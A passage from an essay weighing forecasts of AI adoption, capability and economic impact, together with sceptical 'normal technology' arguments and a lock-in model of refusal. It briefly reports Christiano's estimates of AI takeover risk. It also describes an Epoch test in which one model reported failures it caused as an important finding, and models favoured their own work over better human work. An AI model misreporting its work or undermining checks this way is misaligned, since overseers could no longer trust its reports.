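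Murphy and colleagues also report a forecast for private life. The median expert expected 15% of adults to use AI every day for companionship, emotional support or other social contact in 2030, up from 6% in 2025, and 30% by 2040. Both forecasts describe large changes, but they fall far short of AI shaping most of daily life. If both come true, more than four-fifths of work hours in 2030 will still involve no generative AI, and 85% of adults will not use it daily for social contact.

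The prediction market page *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?* quotes two more of LEAP's medians, 4% of work hours in 2025 and 8% in 2027. According to the page, the institute will judge the forecasts using the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's study of AI use or a similar one. The 6.3% figure for spring 2026 comes from that study, so readers can compare the panel's forecasts with the trend so far.

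AI assisted 4.1% of work hours in the second half of 2024, a figure Murphy and colleagues date to November. If the spring 2026 figure comes from the survey's May round, the share rose by 2.2 percentage points in 18 months, or about 0.12 points a month. At that pace, it would rise another 6.7 points in the 55 months to the end of 2030, reaching 13%. Dating the 4.1% figure to August 2024, when the survey first asked about AI, makes the rise slower and gives 12%.

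The spread of a technology often accelerates in its early years, because each new user can recommend it to others. The other simple assumption is therefore that the share keeps growing by the same percentage each year. It grew by a factor of 1.54, or 28% to 33% a year depending on the starting month. At that pace, it would reach 19% to 23% by the end of 2030.

| Share of US work hours assisted by generative AI | End of 2027 | End of 2030 |
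|---|---|---|
| Straight line from 2024–26 | 8.3–8.6% | 12–13% |
| Constant percentage growth from 2024–26 | 9.3–9.9% | 19–23% |
| LEAP's median expert, 2025 | 8% | 18% |

LEAP's forecast of 18% lies between the two projections, closer to the one that assumes constant percentage growth. The share would have to grow by about 26% a year to reach 18%, which is slightly slower than its growth so far. But it would also have to gain about 2.5 percentage points a year, nearly twice as many as it has been gaining. Constant percentage growth can't last, because AI would then be assisting every working hour in the country before 2038.

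The 18% forecast also seems demanding because more users alone would not be enough to reach it. In the spring of 2026, 39% of workers used AI in a given week, and it assisted about 16% of their hours. If every American worker used AI at that rate, it would assist about 16% of all hours. Users would therefore have to spend more time with AI, and the time they spend using it for work has been flat since late 2024. However, AI agents could take over much more of the work with little change in the measured share.

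The panel's forecast may also be close to the trend partly by luck. The institute showed panellists a baseline of 2%, taken from an early version of the economists' paper, but the economists later revised that estimate to 4.1%. The panellists who said 18% were therefore predicting a ninefold rise, but from the corrected baseline their forecast is a rise of a little over fourfold. Nobody knows what they would have said if they had seen the corrected figure, but a ninefold rise from it would have been 37%.

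### When AI will match skilled workers

Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) concern capability, and they depend heavily on the definition. In its survey of April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile (by 2025 standards) on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
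- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

This is a strict test, because a system that outperformed nearly every lawyer, programmer and analyst would still fail it if good schoolteachers remained better at planning lessons.

The median expert gave 2050 as the date and the median superforecaster 2047, both assuming that most LEAP panellists will agree at some time before 2100 that AGI exists. People often leave out this assumption when they quote the dates. Before asking for the year, the institute asked how likely such agreement was, and the median answer was 80% in both groups. On the same assumption, the experts gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

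Multiplying by the 80% removes the condition and gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The experts' estimate therefore reaches 50% some years after 2050. This is only an approximation, because it multiplies medians that may come from different people. But a 20% chance by 2039 is still high for something that would affect nearly every office job.

Some of LEAP's other figures also need careful reading. In 2025 the institute described three scenarios for AI progress by 2030 and at first reported a 23% chance of the "rapid" one. A reader's comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025) pointed out that panellists had been asked what share of the panel would later choose each scenario as the best match, not how likely each scenario was. The institute then changed its wording.

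The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, expects much faster progress. One of its milestones is the "automated coder", a system so good that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. The simplest of the group's methods for dating this milestone uses three numbers. In 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's most prominent member, estimated that AI was making programmers at AI companies twice as fast. He thought that the gain over normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of about 20 times.

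Going from a twofold speed-up (a gain of 1) to a twentyfold speed-up (a gain of 19) takes about 4.2 doublings of the gain, or 21 months at five months each. Counting from the middle of 2026, that gives the spring of 2028.

The answer depends on figures that nobody has measured well. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, ran an experiment in which programmers worked only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI, although METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. With a starting speed-up of 1.2, the same calculation gives 33 months instead of 21. The forecasts also assume that companies move as fast as is technically possible and that no government slows them down. One of the forecasters judged the full model overconfident and cut the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%.

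Forecasters have moved their dates both later and earlier. *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026), from FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasting tools, compares people who had published at least two precise AGI forecasts under roughly similar definitions. Kokotajlo, his colleague Eli Lifland and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, all moved their dates later during 2025. Everyone in the comparison who revised their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. FutureSearch argues that forecasters who can guess which way they will revise next should already have revised, so a run of changes in one direction suggests that they are reacting too slowly to the evidence.

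A forecast of when AI will automate coding is not a forecast about daily life. A company could replace its last programmer with AI in 2028 while most receptionists still answered the phone themselves. An automated coder would still matter a great deal to AI companies, and perhaps to everyone if it sped up the development of better AI.

### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He helped invent the method of training AI with human feedback used to build modern chatbots, and he joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation that September. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he began with what he called his most important sentence, that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems with their own goals would run things as humans do now, and that anyone trying to stop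 them would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military.

In the days that followed, Christiano gave separate forecasts for AI's capability and for an actual takeover. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports his estimate of a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows down, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. Christiano puts the risk of a takeover in the next year at about 10%, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) gives his estimate over three years as close to 50% if AI companies fail to take proactive steps. A steady 10% a year would add up to only 27% over three years, so Christiano seems to expect the danger to grow unless the companies act.

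Christiano knows an unusual amount about how companies train these systems, and serving on OpenAI's foundation board gives him no obvious reason to frighten people about its products. But these are one person's judgements, and events will test them poorly. If there is no takeover by November 2027, that will be little evidence against a forecast that put the risk at 10%.

The warning also supports Vivancos less than it seems to. A takeover would be domination in the strongest sense, but it could happen before most people had adopted AI, and someone who had used a chatbot every day since 2022 would be no safer than someone who had refused. Christiano wants the companies to stop some of their research now, especially on better algorithms. That advice makes sense only if people can still affect the outcome by holding AI back, which is close to the opposite of telling them to embrace AI before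 it is too late.

### What economists expect

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, tried to separate what AI will be able to do from what it will do to the economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work in the AI industry or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They paid participants, who took eight hours on average to complete the survey. Only about 3% of the experts they contacted completed it. Younger and European economists were more likely to respond, so they weighted the economists' answers to correct for this.

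Everyone considered three scenarios for what AI can do by the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI is a useful assistant that can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take a person five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%.

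They thought moderate or rapid progress more likely than not, but still forecast an economy much like today's. Their median forecast was growth of 2.5% a year up to 2030, about half a percentage point above the typical official projection. According to HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force*, they expected the labour force participation rate, the share of adults who work or are looking for work, to fall from 62.6% to 61% by 2030 and 58.3% by 2050. Part of that decline would come from an ageing population.

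In the rapid scenario, where AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030, the median economist expected labor force participation to fall to 55% by 2050, with economic growth of about 3.5% a year. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall in participation to AI, equivalent to about 10 million lost jobs. Those changes would be painful, but the United States grew at a similar rate after the Second World War. The AI specialists expected growth of 5.3% in the same scenario. The researchers found that differing views about what equally capable AI would do to the economy explain more of the disagreement about the long run than differing views about how fast AI will improve.

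Showing that AI will soon be very capable is therefore not enough to establish premise 1. Many economists would accept that capability and still expect more than half of American adults to be working or looking for work twenty years later. They could be wrong, since nobody has seen an economy with AI of that kind, and forecasts based on history will tend to miss a break with it. Growth and employment are also poor measures of how much AI shapes people's private lives, since a free chatbot that someone consults every evening adds almost nothing to measured output.

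### How the forecasts have done

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of these forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Todd writes about AI, sits on the LEAP panel and argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies had slightly overestimated it.

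The table compares some of the forecasts with what happened. FrontierMath is a set of problems that might each take a doctoral student in mathematics several days. METR's time horizon is the time a human expert needs for software tasks that an AI system completes 80% of the time.

| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 75% by 2030 (LEAP's median expert) | 94% by September 2026 |
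| METR's time horizon | 3 to 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 (all LEAP groups) | Just over 3 hours by May 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of US work hours assisted by AI | 4% in 2025 (LEAP's median expert) | 5.7% |
| Growth and employment | No large effect yet (most forecasters) | No large effect yet |

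The biggest miss was in mathematics. The Clay Mathematics Institute selected seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. That year LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve another, or substantially help to, by 2040, and a quarter of the experts put the chance below 30%. The median for 2030 was 20%, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). In September 2026 OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of the remaining six, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

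One event given a 20% chance doesn't prove a forecaster wrong, since one in five such events should happen. But this one happened about a year into a period of more than five years, and spreading the 20% evenly over that period gives only about a 4% chance of it happening so soon. Todd had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027, and calls this forecast "woefully off". More than 1,000 researchers surveyed in December 2024 were even further off, with a median answer that AI wouldn't solve a problem of this kind until about 2054.

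Todd's "almost everyone" is a slight overstatement. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviewed another set of forecasts, for the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best system scored 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, forecasters expected 60% and the result was 72.6%. On Cybench, a cybersecurity test, their forecast was 20 points too low. So some people predicted a year of progress fairly well, and where they missed badly they were too cautious. The misses in Todd's list also aren't independent. Forecasters who didn't foresee how quickly AI would improve at mathematics got both FrontierMath and the Millennium problem wrong, largely for the same reason.

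How much this should shift the AGI dates is less clear. LEAP's panellists gave theirs in April and May 2026, before the Navier–Stokes result, and some would probably give earlier ones now. But mathematics suits AI unusually well, because a computer can check a proof. LEAP's definition of AGI requires AI to excel in every office occupation, including those where people disagree about what good work is, so a forecaster whose date for a theorem was wrong by decades could still be nearly right about AGI.

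The forecasts of use did better than those of capability. The panellists predicted that 4% of work hours would be AI-assisted by 2025. They had seen a baseline of 2%, so they expected the share to double. The corrected figures show it rising from 4.1% to 5.7%, an increase of about 39%. Todd counts the forecast as another underestimate. It was too low because the panellists had the wrong starting point, but they overestimated how fast the share would grow.

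Revenue doesn't fully support either side. It rose faster than superforecasters expected, so customers were clearly buying more AI. But a software company that runs agents all night can spend far more without any more people using AI, which may be why the evidence from revenue differs from the evidence from working hours.

Forecasts of AI capability have therefore mostly predicted slower progress than occurred. Forecasts of use have been roughly right, and there has been no early economic upheaval, as expected. Premise 1 is about use and influence, so AI's success in mathematics gives it only limited support. The best FrontierMath score rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% the following September, while the share of work hours assisted by AI rose only from 5.7% to 6.3% between the end of 2025 and the spring of 2026. People may need time to find uses for the newer systems, and the data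 on hours end before the strongest of these were released. If the share jumps in 2027, the straight-line projection will have been too low.

Even if AI use keeps growing by a constant percentage, AI would assist less than a quarter of American work hours at the end of 2030, about when Vivancos's five years run out. That falls short of "most of daily life" if the phrase refers to time spent using AI. If it refers to influence over decisions, the forecasts can't settle whether AI will shape most of daily life, and may never do so. Anderson and Rainie's respondents predicted what share of human activities and decisions AI would influence, guide or control, but nobody measures that share today. Unless someone starts to, people in 2036 will have no way of finding out whether the 56% were right.

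## Why sceptics expect the change to take decades

AI's capabilities have grown much faster than its use, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect that gap to last. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025, they predict that AI will transform the economy and society, but over decades. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal, and they argue against seeing it as something like a new species that people may be unable to control. Their forecast describes the median outcome, gives no probabilities and excludes military AI.

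If the sceptics are right, premise 1 fails, because AI won't shape most of daily life within Vivancos's ten years. They give three main reasons. First, it takes time to turn new methods into useful products, and more time for people to change their habits. Second, people have to move carefully where mistakes have serious consequences. Third, organisations gain little from a new technology until they have rebuilt their work around it.

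### From a new method to a changed habit

Narayanan and Kapoor separate four stages of AI's development and adoption that people often conflate. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, and companies turn it into products. People and firms then start using the products, and eventually work, organisations and laws change to suit them. In Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, the language model is the method, a code editor with AI is the product, and early adoption means individuals making simple apps with it. The last stage in the example is "extreme personalization", which presumably means that people have software made to order.

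*Lab vs. Life* compares this picture with the scenario *AI 2027*, in which a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation in its laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor think progress depends on researchers repeatedly learning from real use. A jump in test scores speeds up the first stage but not the others.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even when a company releases a free product to everyone overnight, people still need time to change how they work and to learn where the product goes wrong. About 40% of American adults took up generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, whereas personal computers took three years to reach 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that this comparison ignores how much people use the two technologies and how much a computer cost. Opening a free website is a far smaller decision than buying a computer, and most of ChatGPT's first users already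 owned a phone or a laptop, so they could try it within minutes of hearing about it.

The American data support Narayanan and Kapoor so far, since generative AI assists only a small share of working hours even though nearly half of workers use it. But their answer assumes that AI spreads through people's decisions to take it up. The iPhone update that began summarising Colette's messages required no decision from her, and a company with hundreds of millions of customers can send such an update to all of them in a week. This hardly counts as diffusion in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, because nobody has reorganised their work. It does increase how much AI people encounter, so the speed at which software spreads is better evidence that exposure will rise quickly than that productivity will.

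### Where mistakes are expensive

AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, surpassed every human player after a few hours of practice. Companies have developed self-driving cars through a similar loop, in which better software lets the car drive in more realistic conditions and the driving produces better data for improving the software. This has taken more than two decades because crashes are dangerous, so a car can't learn from a million of them the way a chess program can learn from a million lost games.

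Suppose a dangerous situation arises once every million miles. A fleet of 100 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, will meet it about five times a year, which is very little to learn from. A fleet of 10,000 would meet it about 500 times, but its operator can't responsibly put 10,000 cars on the road until it has shown that the first 100 are safe. So each round of learning can be only somewhat larger than the one before.

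Narayanan and Kapoor see the same gap between capability and reliability in much less dangerous work. An AI agent that books 95 out of 100 trips correctly looks impressive in a demonstration, but at a firm that books 1,000 trips a month, it would strand or misdirect 50 employees every month. Organisations also rely on knowledge that nobody has written down, and privacy rules limit what they can share with an AI company. Each industry, and sometimes each firm, therefore has to do much of the learning separately. Few American workers who prescribe treatments use generative AI to do so, which fits this account, although doctors could have other reasons for not using it.

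Competition could overcome this caution. A firm that waits until its AI is reliable may lose customers to one that doesn't, and then every firm has to hurry. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such races are common and give examples, including steamboat operators and meatpackers in the 19th century. They argue that these races depend on the harm from poor safety falling on others, and that they end when the law holds the companies responsible. In self-driving cars, Waymo was cautious and has the best safety record. Cruise, which expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety helped cause Waymo's success, which is plausible, but the evidence comes from one industry with a handful of firms.

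They also give the counterexample of TikTok, whose success put pressure on other social media companies to fill their feeds with recommendations chosen by software. Market forces didn't stop this, and regulators were slow. They suggest that one difference is that people can usually trace a crash to the car, whereas researchers still disagree about what harm social media does.

Much of the AI that makes decisions about people resembles the social media feed more than the car. If software wrongly rejects a good job applicant, the applicant suffers, but the employer hires one of the other 899 and never notices. Errors slow adoption only when they harm the people who adopt the AI. Narayanan and Kapoor had seen no rapid adoption in high-stakes tasks by 2025, and they say the speed of adoption should be monitored. Hiring software would be a good place to monitor it, because its errors do little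 harm to the employers who adopt it.

### How factories took up the electric motor

The best-known evidence for slow diffusion is the economic historian Paul David's 1990 comparison of computers with the electric dynamo. *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* summarises his figures for homes and factories. Axios' *There is no productivity crisis, experts say* (2018) reports that the economist Chad Syverson gives a similar date for factories.

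| Date | Electricity in the United States |
|---|---|
| 1882 | Thomas Edison opens a central generating station in New York |
| 1899 | 3% of homes have electric light, and motors supply under 5% of factories' mechanical power |
| Until 1919 | At least half of factories have no electricity |
| Early 1920s | Electrification has reached about half of factory power, and central stations have overtaken factories' own generators |

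Electricity was slow to change factories partly because owners had to reorganise the work to gain much from it, not just because they were stubborn. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long shaft, and belts connected the shaft to the machines. Many owners replaced the engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, so they gained little. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order of the work instead of around the shaft. That often meant a new building. It also meant different jobs and training, and more freedom for workers to decide how to do things. Owners in each industry had to find out what worked by trial and error.

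An office that uses a chatbot to write the same weekly report in half the time is like a factory that replaced its steam engine with an electric motor but kept the old drive shaft. The office might gain more by asking whether anyone needs the report, but dropping it would change several people's jobs, and somebody would have to decide who is responsible for the problems people used to find through it.

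The analogy supports the claim that reorganising takes longer than buying equipment. It is much less useful for dating the change, because the result depends on the starting date. Counting forty years from the release of ChatGPT gives 2062. But if today's AI is the latest stage of computing, and the count starts with the first microprocessor in 1971, the forty years ended in 2011.

Later technologies may also have spread faster. Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn't Technology Sped Up Productivity?* reports that steam power took nearly 50 years to show up in American productivity figures and electricity about 40. Axios reports that computers had spread through American businesses by the 1980s, a little more than 25 years after the integrated circuit was invented. These figures aren't quite comparable, because a business can own computers for years before they raise its output. Narayanan and Kapoor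 deny that adoption is necessarily speeding up, and three cases are too few to settle the question.

AI also differs in kind from the electric motor, which couldn't design the factory around itself. An AI agent can do part of the work of fitting itself into a company. It can write the code that connects it to the company's records, turn old manuals into instructions, and test the result. This weakens one of the 2025 essay's examples. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that social media companies' recommendation systems still need about a million lines of code around the AI model. Writing that code is less of an obstacle than it was, because coding is among the work that AI now does best.

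How much time AI saves depends on how much of the work is technical. If a reorganisation takes four years, half of it spent on software, and AI makes the software work ten times as fast, the reorganisation takes 2.2 years. If software is only a fifth of the work, it still takes almost 3.3 years. The rest of the time goes on negotiating with staff, rewriting contracts, satisfying regulators and waiting to see what goes wrong. AI can help with the paperwork, but that doesn't make the other side agree any sooner.

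Some companies may therefore rebuild their work in years rather than decades, while others go hardly any faster than before.

### What AI has done for output so far

Estimates of AI's effect on the whole economy vary widely. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimated in 2025 that AI would make American output 1.5% higher by 2035 than it would be without it. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) cites two estimates of the gain in American productivity over ten years. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated a total gain of at most 0.66%, while Briggs and Kodnani estimated 1.5 percentage points a year, which compounds to about 16%. The two use different measures of productivity, but that explains little of the gap.

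Much of the disagreement comes from two numbers in Acemoglu's method. He breaks the economy into tasks, then multiplies the affected tasks' share of the economy by the average cost saving on them to get a rough overall gain. If AI cuts costs by 20% on tasks that make up 5% of the economy, the gain is about 1%, but if it cuts them by 40% on tasks that make up 40%, the gain is 16%. All three estimates are older than the AI systems of late 2026, and better systems could raise both numbers, though people would still have to use them for those tasks.

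Between November 2025 and January 2026, Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. In the American and British surveys, staff recruit the executives by telephone, check who they are and don't pay them. This matters because paid online surveys of executives can attract large numbers of impostors.

Although 69% of the firms used AI, 89% said it had not affected their productivity over the past three years, and more than 90% said it had not affected employment. To estimate the average effect, the researchers counted a small gain as 2.5%, a large one as 7.5% and no effect as zero, which gave a productivity gain of 0.29% over three years.

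The 69% depends heavily on what counts as using AI. The researchers' definition ranges from text generation to robots and autonomous vehicles, and by that standard 78% of the American firms used it. A US Census Bureau survey put the figure at 18% in December 2025. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and 28% didn't use it at all, so firms counted as using AI have often barely started.

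They expect larger effects over the next three years, predicting on average that AI will raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%, although 60% still expect no effect on productivity. The American executives predict a 2.3% rise in productivity and a 1.2% fall in jobs, which together imply about 1% more output. That would be faster than Penn Wharton's estimate but much slower than Briggs and Kodnani's. These executives have predicted their own sales and staffing a year ahead quite accurately, but the effects of AI over three years are harder to predict. Their employees also disagree with them about jobs, with American workers expecting AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

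National figures don't show a clear effect either. The American economy grew by 2.2% in 2025 while employers added only about 15,000 jobs a month, so each worker seems to have produced more. But this could have happened without AI. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* points out that output has outgrown employment by at least two percentage points in nearly a third of years since 1950.

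A small average effect can hide large effects on particular people. Yotzov and colleagues cite a study of American payroll data which estimates that generative AI cut the relative employment of workers aged 22 to 25 by 16% in the occupations most exposed to it. They also cite a Danish study which found that chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or employment as of 2024.

Narayanan and Kapoor's theory predicts weak productivity figures in the early years of an important technology, but the figures would also be weak if AI were simply not very useful to most firms. The survey can't separate these explanations, but later rounds might, since the researchers plan to repeat it twice a year. Its results could also date quickly, because the executives answered before the strongest models of 2026 came out. In Britain, where the researchers had asked the same questions in early 2025, the share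 of firms using AI rose from 61% to 71% in less than a year.

### A research group tries to automate itself

Epoch AI, which studies progress in AI, has tested more directly whether the latest models can do a job. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Its staff marked the results against the standard they expect of each other, with 100% meaning that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

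*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on its tasks. Epoch would still have rejected or revised every result if an employee had handed it in, and the models may have met the easier requirements, so the score doesn't mean that AI was 65% of the way to replacing Epoch's staff. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models. It allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. An employer who has to catch mistakes like that may save very little time.

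Epoch published results for newer models on 17 November. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the six models tested met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a problem for plans to have AI check AI.

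The best score rose from 65% to 82% in under a month, if Epoch graded both rounds the same way. A newer model could pass some of these tasks within months. Epoch had already left one task, making a basic chart, out of the October test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Hong and colleagues expect the economic effect to grow as models do more tasks well enough that nobody has to fix the result. Adoption could then come in jumps, because a model that does 95% of a task acceptably still needs a supervisor, while one that does all of it may not.

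Even a perfect score would be weak evidence of how long other organisations will take. Epoch is a small group of people who know AI unusually well, wrote the tasks themselves and can change how they work by the next day. A hospital with the same software would first have to decide who is responsible for the software's mistakes.

### How the sceptics' view has moved

Some critics of the 2025 essay object more to the word "normal" than to its dates. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) accepts that AI's effects may well be gradual at first, but argues that this doesn't show AI resembles past technologies, because something without precedent could also begin slowly. The post also rejects the idea that people can keep control of AI without technical breakthroughs. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* discusses an interview in which Narayanan seemed to describe a foreseeable future where chief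 executives leave most or all of their big decisions to AI. Such a world wouldn't be normal in the everyday sense, even if it took thirty years to arrive.

These objections are fair, and they matter for refusal because a slow change gives people more time to act. The extra time doesn't guarantee a good result, since even a slow change can end with AI in charge of decisions.

Narayanan and Kapoor answered some of their readers in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). They found it strange that interest in their essay had surged after OpenAI released GPT-5, which disappointed many people. Their argument concerns the many steps between a capability and its effects on society, so the strength or weakness of one model is no reason to reject or accept it. They also responded to the complaint that their view is almost a tautology, saying it was still worth stating because it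 contradicts the common expectation of superintelligence. That reply makes the view less vulnerable to surprising laboratory results, but it also makes it harder to say what would refute it. The clearest candidate would be rapid adoption of AI in high-stakes work.

By November 2026 the emphasis had changed. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announce a new research organisation and call advanced AI a transformative technology whose capabilities they expect to keep improving quickly. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor had thought a gradual increase in automation more likely than a sudden moment when AI began to improve itself. The new essay reports a first test of AI agents on open-ended research, in which expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. It describes a "growing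 chasm" between tasks whose answers a computer can check and tasks that require judgement.

Kapoor and colleagues still hold that human and organisational change, more than capability, will set the pace of AI's effects on society. But none of the four theses that summarise their position mentions decades, and they now treat the obstacles as something to work on. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years, so they ask whether drug testing could also become faster and how regulators would have to change. They also criticise people who treat today's professions and institutions as fixed, and cite resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

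The pace of change depends partly on what people decide. The change could come sooner than the history of electricity suggests if reformers succeed, or take longer if voters or professions resist.

### Compulsory before productive

Even if sceptics are right that AI will take decades to transform the economy, people may lose the ability to refuse it sooner. The evidence on output is averaged across firms and countries, but the consequences of refusing depend on what a particular employer, bank or school requires. Any of them can require AI long before it makes the country richer.

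Computers followed this pattern. According to Chicago Booth, the economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. By then a travel agent who refused to use a computer would have struggled to book a flight, even though economists were still puzzled by the missing productivity gains.

The survey of executives could miss the same thing, because Yotzov and colleagues measure productivity as sales per employee. Suppose all five advertising agencies in a town start using AI to produce twice as many drafts for each client, and clients come to expect the extra drafts but pay no more for them. Sales per employee would not change, and each agency could truthfully report that AI has had no effect on its productivity. But an agency that went back to the old number of drafts would lose clients, and a copywriter who refused to use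 AI might be fired.

The date when a technology becomes common nationwide can mislead in a similar way. In 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took about twenty more years to reach half. But a machinist whose employer had already installed them had to work with them or find another job.

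## How other people's adoption raises the price of refusing

An employer can make AI hard to refuse by requiring it. But premise 2 also covers cases where nobody requires it, and refusing gets harder only because colleagues, classmates or neighbours have started using AI. Economists have studied this process since the 1980s, mostly in machines and technical standards. They call the end state lock-in: past adoption has made it impractical for any one person or organisation to switch, even if many would prefer another arrangement.

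### Arthur's model

The best-known model of lock-in is by the economist W. Brian Arthur. His *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) showed that chance events can leave an economy with a technology that isn't the best available, and that ordinary taxes and subsidies may do little to change this. An earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), begins with an island where cars have just arrived and there is no law about which side of the road to drive on. Drivers don't mind which side they use, as long as the others use it too. If more of them end up on one side by chance, perhaps because a dog ran into the road, others join them, and eventually everyone drives on that side.

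In the model itself, people arrive one at a time, choose one of two technologies and keep it. The payoff to each person has two parts:

payoff = personal liking for the option + (benefit per fellow user × number of fellow users)

Arthur had steam and petrol cars in mind, but the two options can also be living with AI and living without it. Suppose a woman values life without AI 10 units more than life with it, and each person who picks an option makes it worth 0.5 units more to everybody else. If 60 people use AI and 45 refuse, AI is worth 30 units to her and refusing is worth 10 + 22.5, or 32.5, so she refuses. If ten more people take up AI, it is worth 35 units to her, and she switches. She switches once users outnumber refusers by more than 20, because 0.5 × 20 equals her 10-unit preference for life without AI. She does so even though she dislikes AI as much as before and AI itself may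 not have improved.

Early accidents can decide the result once the model includes a second group, who prefer AI by 10 units and refuse it only if refusers outnumber users by more than 20. Each new arrival is equally likely to come from either group. As long as neither option leads by more than 20, everyone follows their own taste, so the lead moves up or down by one at random with each arrival. Sooner or later one option leads by 21. Both groups then choose it, so its lead keeps growing.

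If the two options start with equal numbers of users, each has a 50% chance of winning. If AI starts ten users ahead, for instance because a phone maker switched it on for its first ten customers, its chance rises to 74%. If AI's supporters prefer it by only 5 units, they switch to refusing sooner, and AI's chance from an equal start is only 34%. Stubborn refusers therefore make refusal more likely to survive, provided they can act on their preference early.

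Some of the model's assumptions fit AI badly. It gives people no option to wait and see, which is what those who hesitate about AI are doing. It also assumes that the benefit of having other users grows without limit. Arthur found that both technologies can survive if this benefit levels off. If other users could never add more than 8 units to AI's value, the woman who prefers life without it by 10 units would never switch, however many people did.

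The example also assumes that refusers benefit from each other, which is only sometimes true. A bank keeps a staffed counter open if enough customers use it, so each customer who uses it instead of the chatbot helps keep it open for the others. A retired teacher who writes her own letters neither gets nor needs such help from other people who write theirs.

People also differ in how many others must do something before they join in. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) illustrates this idea, from the economist Thomas Schelling, with a party where nobody is dancing yet. One person will dance alone, another will join once somebody has started, and others wait for a small crowd. In an office of ten, the first person might use AI regardless, the second if one colleague does, the third if two do, and so on. All ten end up using it, though nine wouldn't have started alone.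 But if the second person had wanted to see two colleagues use it first, adoption would have stopped at one.

### Why AI is not like the telephone

Arthur's formula doesn't specify why fellow users matter. There are several possible reasons, and they don't apply equally to AI.

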